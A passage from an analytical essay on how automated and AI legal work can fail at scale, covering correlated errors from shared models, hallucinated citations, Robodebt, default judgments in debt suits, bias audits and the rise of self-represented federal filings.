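
The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine reverse the trades. His test was what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of them. The programmer showed what he thought the next morning, when he emailed Quoine with the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown".

Parties can prepare for such errors by agreeing on a right to review or cancel a deal. Quoine had published a notice on its website that it might cancel trades at abnormal prices, but the judges held that the notice was not part of its contract with users because Quoine hadn't drawn enough attention to it.

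The majority's test is hard to apply to a language model because the model can give different answers to the same input and its developers don't choose the terms it offers. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind should count if such a system makes a contract without human involvement. In *Quoine* the majority also considered the knowledge of the person running the program. If the landlord read in his agent's log that the plumber had raised his own cap by mistake, and signed anyway, the plumber would have a stronger case. If the log recorded the mistake but the landlord never opened it, a court would have to decide whether he knew what his agent had written, a question *Quoine* doesn't settle.

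## The same mistake repeated across many cases

An agent that miscounts the plumber's deadline can cost him £1,600. Suppose a debt-recovery service runs the same agent for 10,000 clients, and the agent always counts the six years from the day the work ended. Most clients lose nothing, because they come to the service long before the deadline. But some have given a customer extra time to pay, and ask for help after the agent's date has passed but before the real deadline. The service tells each of them that a valid claim has expired, and none of them knows about the others.

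Errors like these are correlated, which means that they tend to occur together because the cases share a cause.

### How one mistake reaches every case

Many firms may buy software that runs on the same model, so a flaw in that model can cause the same mistake at all of them. Geng and Liu made the model in Parthenon replaceable for this reason. They argue that tying a legal system to one model turns that model's blind spots, such as poor date arithmetic, into failures of the whole system. They also note that in Harvey's first results, different model families led in different areas of law, so a firm that uses one model for everything probably has some weaknesses it could avoid.

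Replacing the model doesn't help if the mistake is in the instructions. Parthenon looks up deadlines in a catalogue that covers 66 sets of rules, and follows written procedures chosen by type of matter. If someone entered the wrong starting date for debt claims, the same mistake would affect every debt claim, whichever model did the work. Similarly, if a trade association's standard maintenance contract tied the liability cap to the wrong definition of "Fees", every plumber who used it would have the same hidden exposure.

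An update can introduce a mistake overnight. The company that runs the model may replace it with a new version, or the firm may reword its prompt, and earlier good results are then weak evidence of how the system will perform. Parthenon even revises its own procedures. One model analyzes the failures in a batch of finished work and proposes edits, and Parthenon applies those that pass automatic checks to later matters. Geng and Liu found that this improved the results, but a bad edit that passed the checks would affect as many matters as a good one.

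Agents that run on different models can also fail together because they read the same source. Wang and Saxena simulated a market with 400 trading agents, and one fake headline crashed the market in every run. Lawsuits move too slowly for that kind of crash, but a popular web page that misstates a deadline could mislead agents at many law firms.

### Citations that spread by copying

Errors can also pass from one filing to the next without any shared software. A federal appeal court in Chicago dealt with a likely example in March 2026. Danuta Dec, a Polish citizen, was challenging the immigration authorities' refusal to waive a rule that would have kept her abroad for ten years. According to the opinion in *Dec v. Mullin*, published on FindLaw, her lawyer's brief cited two nonexistent cases and included an invented quotation. These appeared in the section on the standard of review, which sets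 out how closely an appeal court examines the decision before it.

The judges thought the errors looked like AI hallucinations. The lawyer denied using AI and wrote that she had "presumably copied and pasted that portion from another brief" some months earlier, but she couldn't find that brief. The court found her denial plausible because the errors were few and mostly supported a point that nobody disputed. Nobody has confirmed that she copied the passage, but her explanation is believable because the standard of review is much the same in many appeals and lawyers have little reason to rewrite it each time.

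If she was right, a lawyer who never uses AI can still file material that AI made up, and other briefs that drew on the same source may contain it too. The government's lawyers didn't notice the errors either. Dec lost because the statute bars courts from reviewing such refusals, not because of the errors, and the court only admonished her lawyer.

Court decisions can also spread invented cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives an example from *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York decision that first made fake AI citations widely known. The judge attached a copy of one invented case, *Varghese*, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. Westlaw and Lexis, the main commercial databases of American law, added the full text and linked it to other invented cases. Within days they had replaced the text with an image.

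Lexis and Westlaw now put a warning above any decision that discusses invented authorities, and they leave the false citations in place without links. By 5 June 2026, Lexis had marked 889 decisions and Westlaw 797. They have occasionally linked an invented case to a real one with the same citation, which would make the invented case look genuine. Lexis is introducing a system to prevent this.

The precautions seem to have worked for *Varghese*. By Lexis's count, other courts have cited *Mata* 289 times, but UNC Law Library found only one court that had cited *Varghese*, in a decision about the dangers of hallucinated cases. However, the warnings cover court decisions, not the old briefs in a law firm's files. An agent that searches those files for a standard paragraph could find an invented case in a document that a respected colleague signed.

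### Why the average conceals the risk

A firm's average error rate across many similar cases doesn't show whether the errors come a few at a time or all at once.

Suppose there are N cases, each with a probability p of containing an error, and errors in any two cases have correlation r. The errors are independent if r = 0, while the cases are either all right or all wrong if r = 1. The expected number of errors is Np for any r.

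The variance measures how far the actual number tends to fall from the expected one. Each case contributes p(1−p) to it. Each of the N(N−1) ordered pairs of different cases contributes another rp(1−p), because an error in one makes an error in the other more likely. Added together, these give:

Variance = Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)r]

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. For 10,000 cases and an error rate of 1%, it grows quickly with r:

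| Correlation r | Expected errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 33 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 223 |
| 1 | 100 | 995 |

These correlations are illustrative, because none of the studies described here measured r for a legal caseload. An r of 0.05 has a nearly negligible effect on any two cases, raising the chance that both are wrong from 0.01% to 0.06%, but the effect adds up across the roughly 50 million pairs in a caseload of 10,000.

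The number of errors can't fall below zero, so a standard deviation of 223 around a mean of 100 implies that most batches have fewer errors than average and a few have far more. Suppose the debt-recovery service handles 10,000 cases a month. In a normal month its error rate is 0.5%, or about 50 errors. But each month has a one in twenty chance of a faulty update that raises the rate to 10.5%, or about 1,050 errors. The long-run average is still 100 a month, and the correlation is just under 0.05.

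The service has a 60% chance of getting through its first ten months without a month of 1,050 errors. It could then honestly report an error rate of 0.5%, half the true long-run rate, and its clients would have no warning that such a month could come.

When errors are correlated, taking on more cases does little to make the number of errors more predictable. With an error rate of 1% and independent errors, the standard deviation of the number of errors is 10% of the mean for 10,000 cases and 1% for a million. If the correlation between errors in any two cases is 0.05, the standard deviation is more than twice the mean for both caseloads.

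### Algorithmic monoculture and outcome homogenisation

Most of the theory on shared algorithms concerns hiring. In their paper *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) define algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy the harvest if every field has the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without a comparable disaster.

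In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate than its own but identical for both firms. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the best-ranked person still available. Suppose the vendor ranks Ann first, Carl second and Beth third, although Beth is better than Carl. If both firms use this ranking, they hire Ann and Carl. A firm using its own ranking would also make mistakes, but not necessarily this one, so it might have hired Beth.

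Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that both firms can make worse hires on average when they use the vendor's algorithm than when neither does, even though each firm gains by using it whatever the other does. If the rankings meet two conditions, this happens at some level of accuracy. The result applies to algorithms that are only somewhat better than human judgment, since a perfect ranking would always pick the best two candidates.

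This theorem applies only loosely to law, because it depends on firms competing for the same candidates, and one plumber doesn't usually lose his claim because another wins. A closer parallel may be how law develops. If a hundred lawyers each decide how to challenge a standard contract term, judges will hear several arguments, but if one model decides for all of them, judges may hear the same mediocre argument a hundred times, and a better one may never reach a court.

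In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) studied outcome homogenisation, the extent to which the same people get a bad outcome from every decision-maker they deal with. They measured it by dividing the observed share of people whom every algorithmic system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently.

Suppose a tenant asks three chatbots whether she has a defence against eviction, and each chatbot is wrong for 10% of tenants. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong for 0.1% of tenants. If all three are wrong for 2%, that is 20 times the rate expected from independent errors, and a second or third opinion is worth much less than it seems.

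In tests on three datasets, Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing training data consistently made systems more likely to fail the same people. Sharing an underlying model had mixed effects. Outcomes were more alike when developers trained only a small final layer on top of the model than when they retrained the model itself. Legal products that consist of a popular model and a long prompt are probably closer to the first arrangement, but the researchers didn't test legal products, and the models they used are much older than current agents.

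### Whether different models make the same mistakes

A firm that uses several models, or has one check another, may still get shared errors. In legal tests, the models in Drozdov and colleagues' study tended to fail on the same questions, and the agents in Geng and Liu's runs made much the same five classes of error in every area of practice. But models can fail the same question in different ways, and these results don't show how often they gave the same wrong answer.

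Studies outside law have measured how often different models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In one set, where each question had three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In a harder set, usually with ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, but accurate models from different companies also had highly correlated errors.

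This matters for software that uses one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given.

In a simulation, 20 firms each screened job applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had picked interviewees at random. Some of this agreement between firms is legitimate, since an unqualified applicant should do badly everywhere.

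*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The study gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Averaging the forecasts of n equally accurate forecasters whose errors have correlation r is as good as averaging those of n ÷ [1 + (n−1)r] independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent models. Wang and Saxena cite a similar result, in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

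In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) dispute how much of this agreement is excessive. Garg had worked on the earlier paper with Kim, and Raghavan on the one with Kleinberg. They point out that two independent students will both tend to fail the hard questions in an exam. When they allowed for the difficulty of each question and the appeal of each wrong option, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative.

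Their second experiment complicates this conclusion. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models appeared independent, although they probably share much of their design and training. The correlation appeared only when they added models from other companies. If every model in a sample has the same blind spot, the shared weakness will look like a hard question in the statistics. Jo and colleagues conclude that they can't tell which explanation is right for the main dataset.

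When two chatbots make the same mistake, a client who uses one to check the other gets the wrong answer whatever the cause. But a firm that wants to fix the problem needs to know the cause. If it is shared training, a more varied set of models would help. If the questions are hard, another model won't help much, and the firm should send those questions to a lawyer.

Legal strategy often involves choosing between several acceptable options, and models may be more uniform than people in these choices too. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports that when participants had no reason to agree or disagree, language models' choices were much more alike than humans'. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that AI programming assistants made code more uniform in style and detail, but overall approaches to a problem remained varied. It warns that approaches could also converge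 when users believe the model knows better and let it choose. Litigants without a lawyer are often in that position.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is the clearest historical example of one legal mistake applied at scale. The government wanted to recover social security benefits that it believed people had received in error. Its software compared two sets of income records and did simple arithmetic, without using a language model.

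Australian benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's records covered longer periods. The software divided the recorded income evenly across the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a casual worker earned A$13,000 in ten fortnights and claimed benefits for the other sixteen, when she earned nothing. Averaging would assign her A$500 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she would appear to have concealed A$8,000 while on benefits, although all her reports were correct.

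The scheme then required her to explain the difference. If she didn't supply enough information, the government treated the shortfall as a debt and could take the money from later benefits, tax refunds or her bank account. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. During the case, the government admitted that debts based on averaging had no proper legal basis.

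An ordinary accuracy check might have missed this, because the software did the division correctly. The mistake was the legal premise that an average could prove what somebody had earned in a particular fortnight. Every debt that rested only on that premise had the same defect.

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard individual challenges to government decisions, found the mistake and repeatedly rejected income averaging. It did so in at least 424 cases, or about one for every thousand people affected, according to a later public inquiry cited in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the transcript of a ministerial interview. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of five decisions that explained why the scheme was unlawful.

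The scheme continued for more than two and a half years after that decision. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the inquiry found that the department running the scheme "felt free to reject the reasoning" in these rulings. The department also didn't appeal them to the tribunal's second tier, where the cases would have become public, and this kept other recipients from learning that people like them were winning.

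A private company could do much the same without intending to conceal anything. If the debt-recovery service wrongly told a client that a claim had expired, and the client complained, the service could pay compensation and close the file. The agent would keep applying the rule that caused the error unless somebody asked whether it had affected other clients.

Refunds couldn't undo all the damage. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment that approved a further A$475 million in compensation, refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts. It also notes that the government had received legal advice that averaging was unlawful. Robodebt was therefore a failure of officials as much as of software, and it isn't evidence of how often automated legal work goes wrong. It does show that a mistake in a system can continue despite hundreds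 of correct rulings in individual cases.

### The case for uniform work

Mistakes made the same way in every case are often easier to correct once someone decides to do so. By June 2021, the Australian government had refunded A$707.9 million of the A$751 million it had recovered. It could identify the affected people because it had used the same method on all of them, although finding them took a large and expensive programme. Westlaw and Lexis also removed the text of *Varghese* for all their users within days, whereas nobody can withdraw every brief that lawyers have copied from one another.

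If 10,000 lawyers had each miscounted deadlines in their own way, finding one mistake would do little to help find the others. The debt-recovery service, by contrast, could correct its rule once and search its records for every client who had agreed to late payment. But the correction would come too late for clients whose real deadline had already passed.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make a similar argument about hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. They write that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when outcomes depend on one algorithm than when it results from many algorithms interacting. They also reject the claim that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. If there are 90 jobs for 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job however the firms choose. A candidate ranked second at one firm can still get the job at the next.

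That argument is weaker in law, because there is no fixed number of valid claims. If a model wrongly finds no defence for a thousand tenants, no other tenants gain one as a result. Hedden and Raghavan accept that more people would succeed under varied algorithms if each firm hired everyone above a fixed score. Legal claims are closer to that situation, since a court should judge each on its own merits.

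Hedden and Raghavan see a stronger objection in the fact that varied algorithms bring in more information and are more likely to try something new. Combining the algorithms into one system could preserve much of this benefit, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is practical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the harm in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk there. It leaves open whether the same is true of other models.

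Lawyers working in place of uniform software would vary in skill and share errors through textbooks, templates and habit, as the history of the pari passu clause shows. Even if their errors were independent, they might make more of them. At an error rate of 3%, they would make about 300 errors in every 10,000 cases, rarely fewer than 250 or more than 350. The service with the occasional faulty update would average 100. Over twenty months, its clients would suffer about 2,000 errors, compared with 6,000 for the lawyers' clients.

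These rates are invented, but they show what the choice depends on. The software does less harm in total, and about half of its errors come from faulty updates. If the service detects a faulty update in its first week, before deadlines pass and settlements become final, it can prevent most of those errors. If nobody notices for years, as with a hidden contract term, a rare fault can become permanent, and the software could do more harm than the lawyers.

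## Who bears the harm

An error in automated legal work does little harm if the person it affects notices it and can object. If an agent sues the plumber's customer for £2,000 when he owes only £200, he can show the court his receipts, provided he kept them. Such errors become an injustice when they repeatedly affect people who can't detect or contest them, as happened under Robodebt.

The people most exposed to harm are opponents of automated claimants, users who have no lawyer to check the software's advice, and everyone else with a case waiting in the same court. Clients can also suffer from their own lawyer's use of AI, but they can at least hold that lawyer responsible.

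### Claims that nobody answers

A court usually learns about a mistake from the side that didn't make it. In mass debt collection, that side is usually absent.

The best data come from the United States, where businesses filed up to 4.7 million debt suits in 2022 (Pew Charitable Trusts, *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs*, 2025). Many of the plaintiffs are debt buyers, companies that buy old debts cheaply and try to collect them. In places with data, more than 70% of debt suits end in default judgment (Pew Charitable Trusts, *To Reform Debt Collection Litigation, Courts Need Better Data*, 2022). No national database of outcomes exists, so the national rate is unknown.

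Newer figures don't always measure the same thing. The Virginia Poverty Law Center (2025) found that 71% of the Virginia debt cases it studied from 2019 to 2024 ended in judgment for the collector, but that includes cases where the defendant appeared and lost. In the center's *Rubber Stamp Injustice in Virginia Courts*, its director puts the default rate for debt buyers' suits alone at 90%.

Court procedure affects how many people default. The Minnesota State Bar Association's *Minnesota Consumer Debt Litigation* (2023) compares the state's two kinds of court. For smaller debts, the collector chooses which one to use. In conciliation court, which handles small claims, every case automatically gets a hearing date, and 54% of debt cases end in default. In district court, defendants generally have to answer in writing and pay $285 if they file the answer with the court, and 82% of debt cases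 end in default.

The papers in a district court case can also arrive up to a year before the collector files anything. Papers that arrive this early have no case number, and some people mistake them for a scam. Cases that settle before filing may explain some of the gap between the two courts, but the Association thinks they are unlikely to explain all of it.

Judges normally choose between the parties' accounts, so a claim goes untested when the defendant doesn't answer it. She may have already paid the debt, the collector may have confused her with somebody else, or the limitation period may have run out, but she generally has to raise these defences herself. In Minnesota's district courts, staff can enter a default judgment without a judge. If an agent mistakenly sued on a debt after the limitation period had run out, the court could easily rule for the collector.

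Some states require debt collectors to prove their claims even when the defendant doesn't respond, but this only protects defendants if someone checks the proof. *More Paper in Connecticut* (Aneja, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 88 randomly chosen suits by debt buyers in small claims court. None met all the documentation rules. All but one lacked a copy of the contract, and none included the required statement about the limitation period. The court still gave default judgment in most of the suits. A missing contract doesn't prove that the debt was wrong, so the study doesn't show how many people lost cases they should have won.

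Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) reports that, in preliminary results from a project with the Los Angeles Superior Court, human reviewers of debt claims made 53% fewer errors with AI support than without it.

### What a 2% error rate does

Suppose a collector's agent prepares 10,000 claims, and 2% of them name the wrong person, ask for the wrong amount or rely on an expired debt. That is 200 wrong claims. If 70% of defendants default, and wrong claims are no more or less likely to go unanswered than others, the result is:

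10,000 × 0.02 × 0.70 = 140 wrong judgments

The other 60 wrong claims meet an answer, though some of them may succeed anyway.

The number of wrong judgments changes if people sued by mistake default more or less often than other defendants. If the agent often uses outdated addresses, many of the people it wrongly sues will never see the papers. If 95% of the 200 people wrongly sued defaulted, there would be 190 wrong judgments. But people who owe nothing may be more willing to fight, and if only 40% of the 200 defaulted, there would be 80.

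Most of this would not appear in the collector's own records. Suppose half of the 60 people who answer a wrong claim win. The collector then sees 30 losses in 10,000 cases, an apparent error rate of 0.3%, while the 140 wrong judgments count as wins. A developer who used those results to improve the agent would train it to treat wrong claims as successes.

The 2% figure is invented, because the court data don't separate AI-prepared claims from the rest. It is also unclear how much AI has contributed to the growth in debt suits. Legal Newsline's *Lawsuits surged in already busy L.A. courts in 2025* (2026) reports more than 182,000 debt claims in Los Angeles and Orange counties in 2025, nearly 30% more than the year before. The study behind that count lists automation and AI among the causes, along with economic pressure. In The New York Times' *It’s Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take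 Consumers to Court* (2026), Stanford law professor David Freeman Engstrom says the marginal cost of these suits has fallen, so collectors can profit from smaller debts.

The National Center for State Courts found that contract cases rose by 21% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, and suggested that AI might be partly responsible. But ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so chatbots can't explain the first increase. Older software for sorting debts and filling in forms may have contributed.

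A wrong judgment can be expensive even if the debt is small. In Virginia, a collector with a judgment can take up to a quarter of the debtor's pay and everything in her bank account. Courts there can issue an arrest warrant when a debtor misses a hearing about what she owns, and between 2019 and 2023 they issued warrants for 582 people in the debt cases that the Virginia Poverty Law Center studied. The Pew Charitable Trusts describes a Michigan woman who lost 25% of her wages for more than eight weeks over a five-year-old utility bill she hadn't known about.

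The Minnesota State Bar Association found that debt collectors sue Black and Latino residents at more than twice the rate of non-Hispanic White residents. Even if the software's error rate and the default rate were the same for every group, Black and Latino residents would still receive more than twice as many wrong judgments per person as non-Hispanic White residents.

### Advice that changes with the client

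Software can also treat its own users unequally, and they would find it hard to notice. A tenant who asks a chatbot about her eviction cannot see what advice it would have given somebody with a different name.

An auditor can make that comparison by writing one account of the dispute, changing only the tenant's name, and asking the model whether to fight the eviction and how likely the tenant is to win. She has to run each version many times because the model's answers vary. If it advised Emily to fight in 80% of 1,000 runs and Lakisha in 70%, the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The auditor can test dialect and language in the same way, though a bilingual lawyer should check that the translation hasn't changed the facts. Some differences in advice are legitimate, such as when an immigration client's nationality changes which rules apply.

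Two studies from 2024 suggest that such audits are worth doing. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found that language models were more likely to convict hypothetical defendants, and to sentence them to death, when the defendants used African American English instead of standard American English. Amit Haim and colleagues changed the names in requests for advice, such as how to negotiate a purchase, and found that names common among Black women led to the least favourable answers.

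Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, and neither study tested legal advice to a client, so the studies are weak evidence about current products, which may be better or worse. The research scores don't resolve this uncertainty either, because an all-pass rate comes from one version of each question. A model could score well and still give worse advice when a client writes in Spanish.

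Programs that detect AI-written text can harm people who don't use AI. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites Stanford research that found these programs disproportionately flag the work of non-native English writers. A court that used such a program to pick out filings for extra scrutiny could wrongly suspect an immigrant who had written every word himself.

### The rise in self-represented filings

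Two large studies examine what has happened in the American federal courts since ChatGPT's release. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) analysed more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. They matched many of these cases to 46 million entries from court dockets, which list all the filings and orders in a case.

| Self-represented cases | Before generative AI | Since then |
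|---|---|---|
| Share of civil filings | About 11% | 16.8% (fiscal year 2025) |
| Filings per year | 23,210 | 41,490 (fiscal year 2025) |
| Docket entries per case in the first 180 days | 16.9 | 23.3 (spring 2025) |
| Dismissed by a judge | About 60% | 63% |
| Settled | About 20% | 23% |
| Lost | 19% | 13% |
| Won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The last four rows cover only cases that ended within 180 days. Shah and Levy used this limit because the recent cases that have already ended are mostly quick ones, and comparing them with all the older cases would be misleading.

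The number of people who brought a case without a lawyer almost doubled, while the number who defended one alone fell slightly. The increase was mostly in types of case that people often brought without a lawyer even before ChatGPT, such as civil rights and foreclosure. There was little increase in patent and product liability cases.

The total number of docket entries from self-represented cases matters most to the courts. By spring 2025, it was 158% higher per court than before generative AI, because there were nearly 1.9 times as many cases and about 1.4 times as many entries in each. Entries per case also rose 23% in cases with lawyers, so people without lawyers aren't the only source of the increase.

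More docket entries don't necessarily mean proportionally more work, since a scheduling notice counts the same as a long motion. Shah and Levy found that, so far, about the same share of self-represented cases finish within 180 days as before the pandemic. Other people waiting for a judge therefore face a risk of delay, but no delay has been measured yet. The risk is serious because only Congress can add federal judgeships, and it has added few since 1990.

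To look for AI use directly, Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints, the documents that start a case, through the AI detector Pangram. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. The share it flagged then rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. Kalish probably took the 18% he attributed to self-represented litigants from this result, but the sample also included complaints by lawyers and had too few by people without lawyers.

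Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* (2026) covered about 2.8 million filings and found that the share with a self-represented plaintiff rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release to 16.94% after it. Shah and Levy's similar figure of about 17% is not directly comparable, because it is for a single year and a broader set of filings, while Cohen-Sasson's is an average over almost three years. His quarterly figures show an accelerating rise instead of a sudden jump, which is consistent with people gradually adopting a new tool.

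He then examined the text of 12,842 complaints by self-represented litigants in the two broad categories where growth was strongest. His measure of AI use combined unusually even sentence lengths, words that language models favour, and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also met this standard, so he subtracted the share that did. Among complaints that didn't use a court's standard form, the remaining increase was 13.9 percentage points.

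The flagged complaints contained more legal citations, with a median of 6.01 per thousand words compared with 4.40 for unflagged ones from the same period. But judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others. Among the few cases with a clear winner, flagged plaintiffs won 6.4% and unflagged plaintiffs won 8.4%. The flagged plaintiffs had only three wins in 47 cases, so their win rate is almost no evidence of whether AI helps or hurts a plaintiff's chance of winning.

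This is compatible with the nearly stable outcomes in Shah and Levy's data. If one complaint in seven had a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher than the rest, the overall rate would rise by only about one point.

The higher dismissal rate has several possible explanations. Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI may add citations without adding the specific facts a complaint needs. AI may also make weak claims easier to file, or persuade people that their claims are strong, as Nippon Life alleges happened to Dela Torre. AI harms people with good claims if it makes those claims look vague, but if it helps people file claims that were always going to fail, the dismissal rate rises without harm to anyone with a good claim.

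### The dispute over causes and burdens

Georgetown Law argues that Shah and Levy can't show that AI caused the increase. Shah and Levy disclaim any causal finding in their introduction, but they call the increase "technology-driven" in their conclusion.

Economic hardship is one alternative explanation. Filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT, and household debt has grown since. According to the Georgetown critique, the self-represented share also rose from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, during and after the financial crisis. This weakens the claim that the share was stable for two decades. But the recent rise was faster, at more than five percentage points in the two years to fiscal 2025.

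Hardship also doesn't explain the growth well. People who fall behind on their bills become defendants, but the growth came from plaintiffs. If hardship had left more plaintiffs unable to pay a lawyer, we would expect a larger share to ask the court to waive its filing fee, but Cohen-Sasson found that this share fell from 42.3% to 35.9% of self-represented cases. The number of waivers probably still rose by about 30% because there were so many more cases, but the number of litigants without a waiver rose much faster.

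State courts may be different. *Economic Pains Drive Up Financial Civil Cases In State Courts* (Karp, 2026) reports on a study that links a recent increase in financial cases there to economic pressure on households.

Politics better explains part of the increase in the self-represented share. The largest jump came in 2025, when the Trump administration cut back federal enforcement of consumer and civil rights law, and people may have sued because the agencies no longer did so for them. But the share had already risen from 11.4% to 14.5% in fiscal 2024, before that administration took office.

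Georgetown Law also distrusts the AI detector, partly because the benchmark that Shah and Levy cite for its accuracy didn't include legal text. The detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints in their own sample, which partly answers this objection. But their sample contained few complaints by self-represented people, so the detector could make more mistakes with those. It may also miss AI text that somebody has reworded, in which case 18% is too low. Cohen-Sasson used a different method and also found a clear increase.

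A more basic problem is that AI text in a complaint doesn't show that AI caused the lawsuit. Somebody who would have sued anyway may have used ChatGPT to write the complaint. The timing, the types of case and the flagged text together make it likely that AI contributed to the rise, but they don't show how much.

The critique also objects to calling self-represented people a burden on the courts, noting that they now lose less often and settle more often. But dismissals also rose, so the combined share of losses and dismissals fell only from about 79% to 76%.

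Case numbers strengthen the objection. Self-represented litigants made 41,490 federal filings nationwide in fiscal 2025, while Virginia alone had more than 190,000 debt collection suits in 2024. Federal cases usually take more of a judge's time, but a court system worried about volume would have good reason to look at debt collectors first. A rule against AI in self-represented filings would not affect debt collectors' claims, and could remove the only help some defendants have.

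### When the alternative is no help

Most people who defend a debt suit don't have the option of using a lawyer instead of a chatbot. *Legal Representation in Virginia* (2025), from the Legal Services Corporation, a federally funded body that pays for much of American legal aid, found that 79% of debt collectors had lawyers between 2018 and 2023, compared with 2% of consumers. In Minnesota, legal aid helped in 3,000 debt cases from 2019 to 2021, while collectors filed about 178,000. An estimated 82% of the cases filed were against people who earned too much to qualify for legal aid, though many of them couldn't afford a private lawyer either.

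For these people, even mediocre help could be valuable. A defendant who says nothing loses almost automatically, while a short answer can force the collector to prove the debt. None of the 88 Connecticut suits had all the required documents, so many collectors might have struggled to do so. A chatbot needs only basic law to tell a defendant that she has 21 days to respond, can ask for the contract, and should mention the payment she has already made. It could still do damage, for instance by admitting a debt she doesn't owe, but that risk has to be weighed against a default judgment.

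Plaintiffs can benefit too. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare* reports that self-represented filings in Vermont rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all the growth came from people with stalled green card or citizenship applications who wanted a court to order the immigration authorities to decide. Online guides told them to draft the complaint with Microsoft's Copilot, pay a freelance lawyer $150 to review it, and file in Vermont because the court there was reputedly fast. The filings created a great deal of work for one court, but many of these people may have had a good claim that they couldn't have afforded to bring in the usual way.

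The national figures also look better for litigants in absolute terms. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. The data don't show what the plaintiffs received, but some presumably got something they wouldn't have got without suing.

Cohen-Sasson distinguishes access to drafting, the ability to produce a complaint, from access to a remedy, and his results suggest that AI has expanded access to drafting more. He argues that this access has some value of its own, because people care about being heard even if they lose. About 79% of the flagged complaints came from people who hadn't appeared in his sample before, compared with 70% of the others, so AI isn't only helping a few habitual litigants file more.

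A user benefits less from being heard if she misunderstood her chances. The federal filing fee is $405, the case may take months, and a dismissal can prevent her from bringing the same claim again with better advice. A confident answer may also stop her from looking for a lawyer who would have taken the case. There is little sign of this on a large scale, since the number of cases with lawyers has stayed about the same, but new clients could have replaced those who went without a lawyer.

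### Measuring whether people are better off

Win rates are a poor way to decide whether AI helps people without lawyers. Suppose 1,000 people have a grievance and can't afford a lawyer. Without AI, 100 of them sue and 10 win. With AI, 200 sue and 15 win. The win rate falls from 10% to 7.5%, but five more people win.

But 95 more people have sued and lost. If a win is worth $10,000 and a loss costs only the $405 fee, the group gains $50,000 and loses about $38,000. If each loss also costs $200 in missed work, the losses exceed the gains. These figures exclude the opponents' costs of defending against 95 more failed claims.

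Court records can't provide these numbers because they omit people who had a claim or a defence and did nothing. Comparing flagged complaints with unflagged ones doesn't solve the problem, since the people who use AI may have had weaker cases to begin with.

A randomised trial would be more informative. Legal aid offices and court help centres already turn many people away, and they could offer some of them, chosen at random, an AI tool and give the rest the usual leaflet. Researchers would follow everybody for a year or two, including those who never file anything, and record who defaulted, missed a deadline or was sanctioned, and how much each person finally paid or received. Some people in the leaflet group would use ChatGPT anyway, so the trial would measure what the tool adds to what people already do.

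A third group given a ten-minute call with a lawyer would be a useful comparison. If the call worked as well as the software, the main benefit might come from being told to answer at all.

The trial should start in state courts with people who face debt suits, because silence is most common there and the potential benefit is probably greatest. Shah and Levy call for research on state courts, as does Cohen-Sasson, who also wants studies of defendants, surveys of litigants, and lawyers' assessments of whether the claims had merit.

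Even a good trial of this kind would miss the effect on other people in the queue. If the tool led twice as many defendants to answer, people without it would wait longer for a hearing. To measure that, researchers would have to introduce the tool in some courts and not in others, then compare how long everyone waited.

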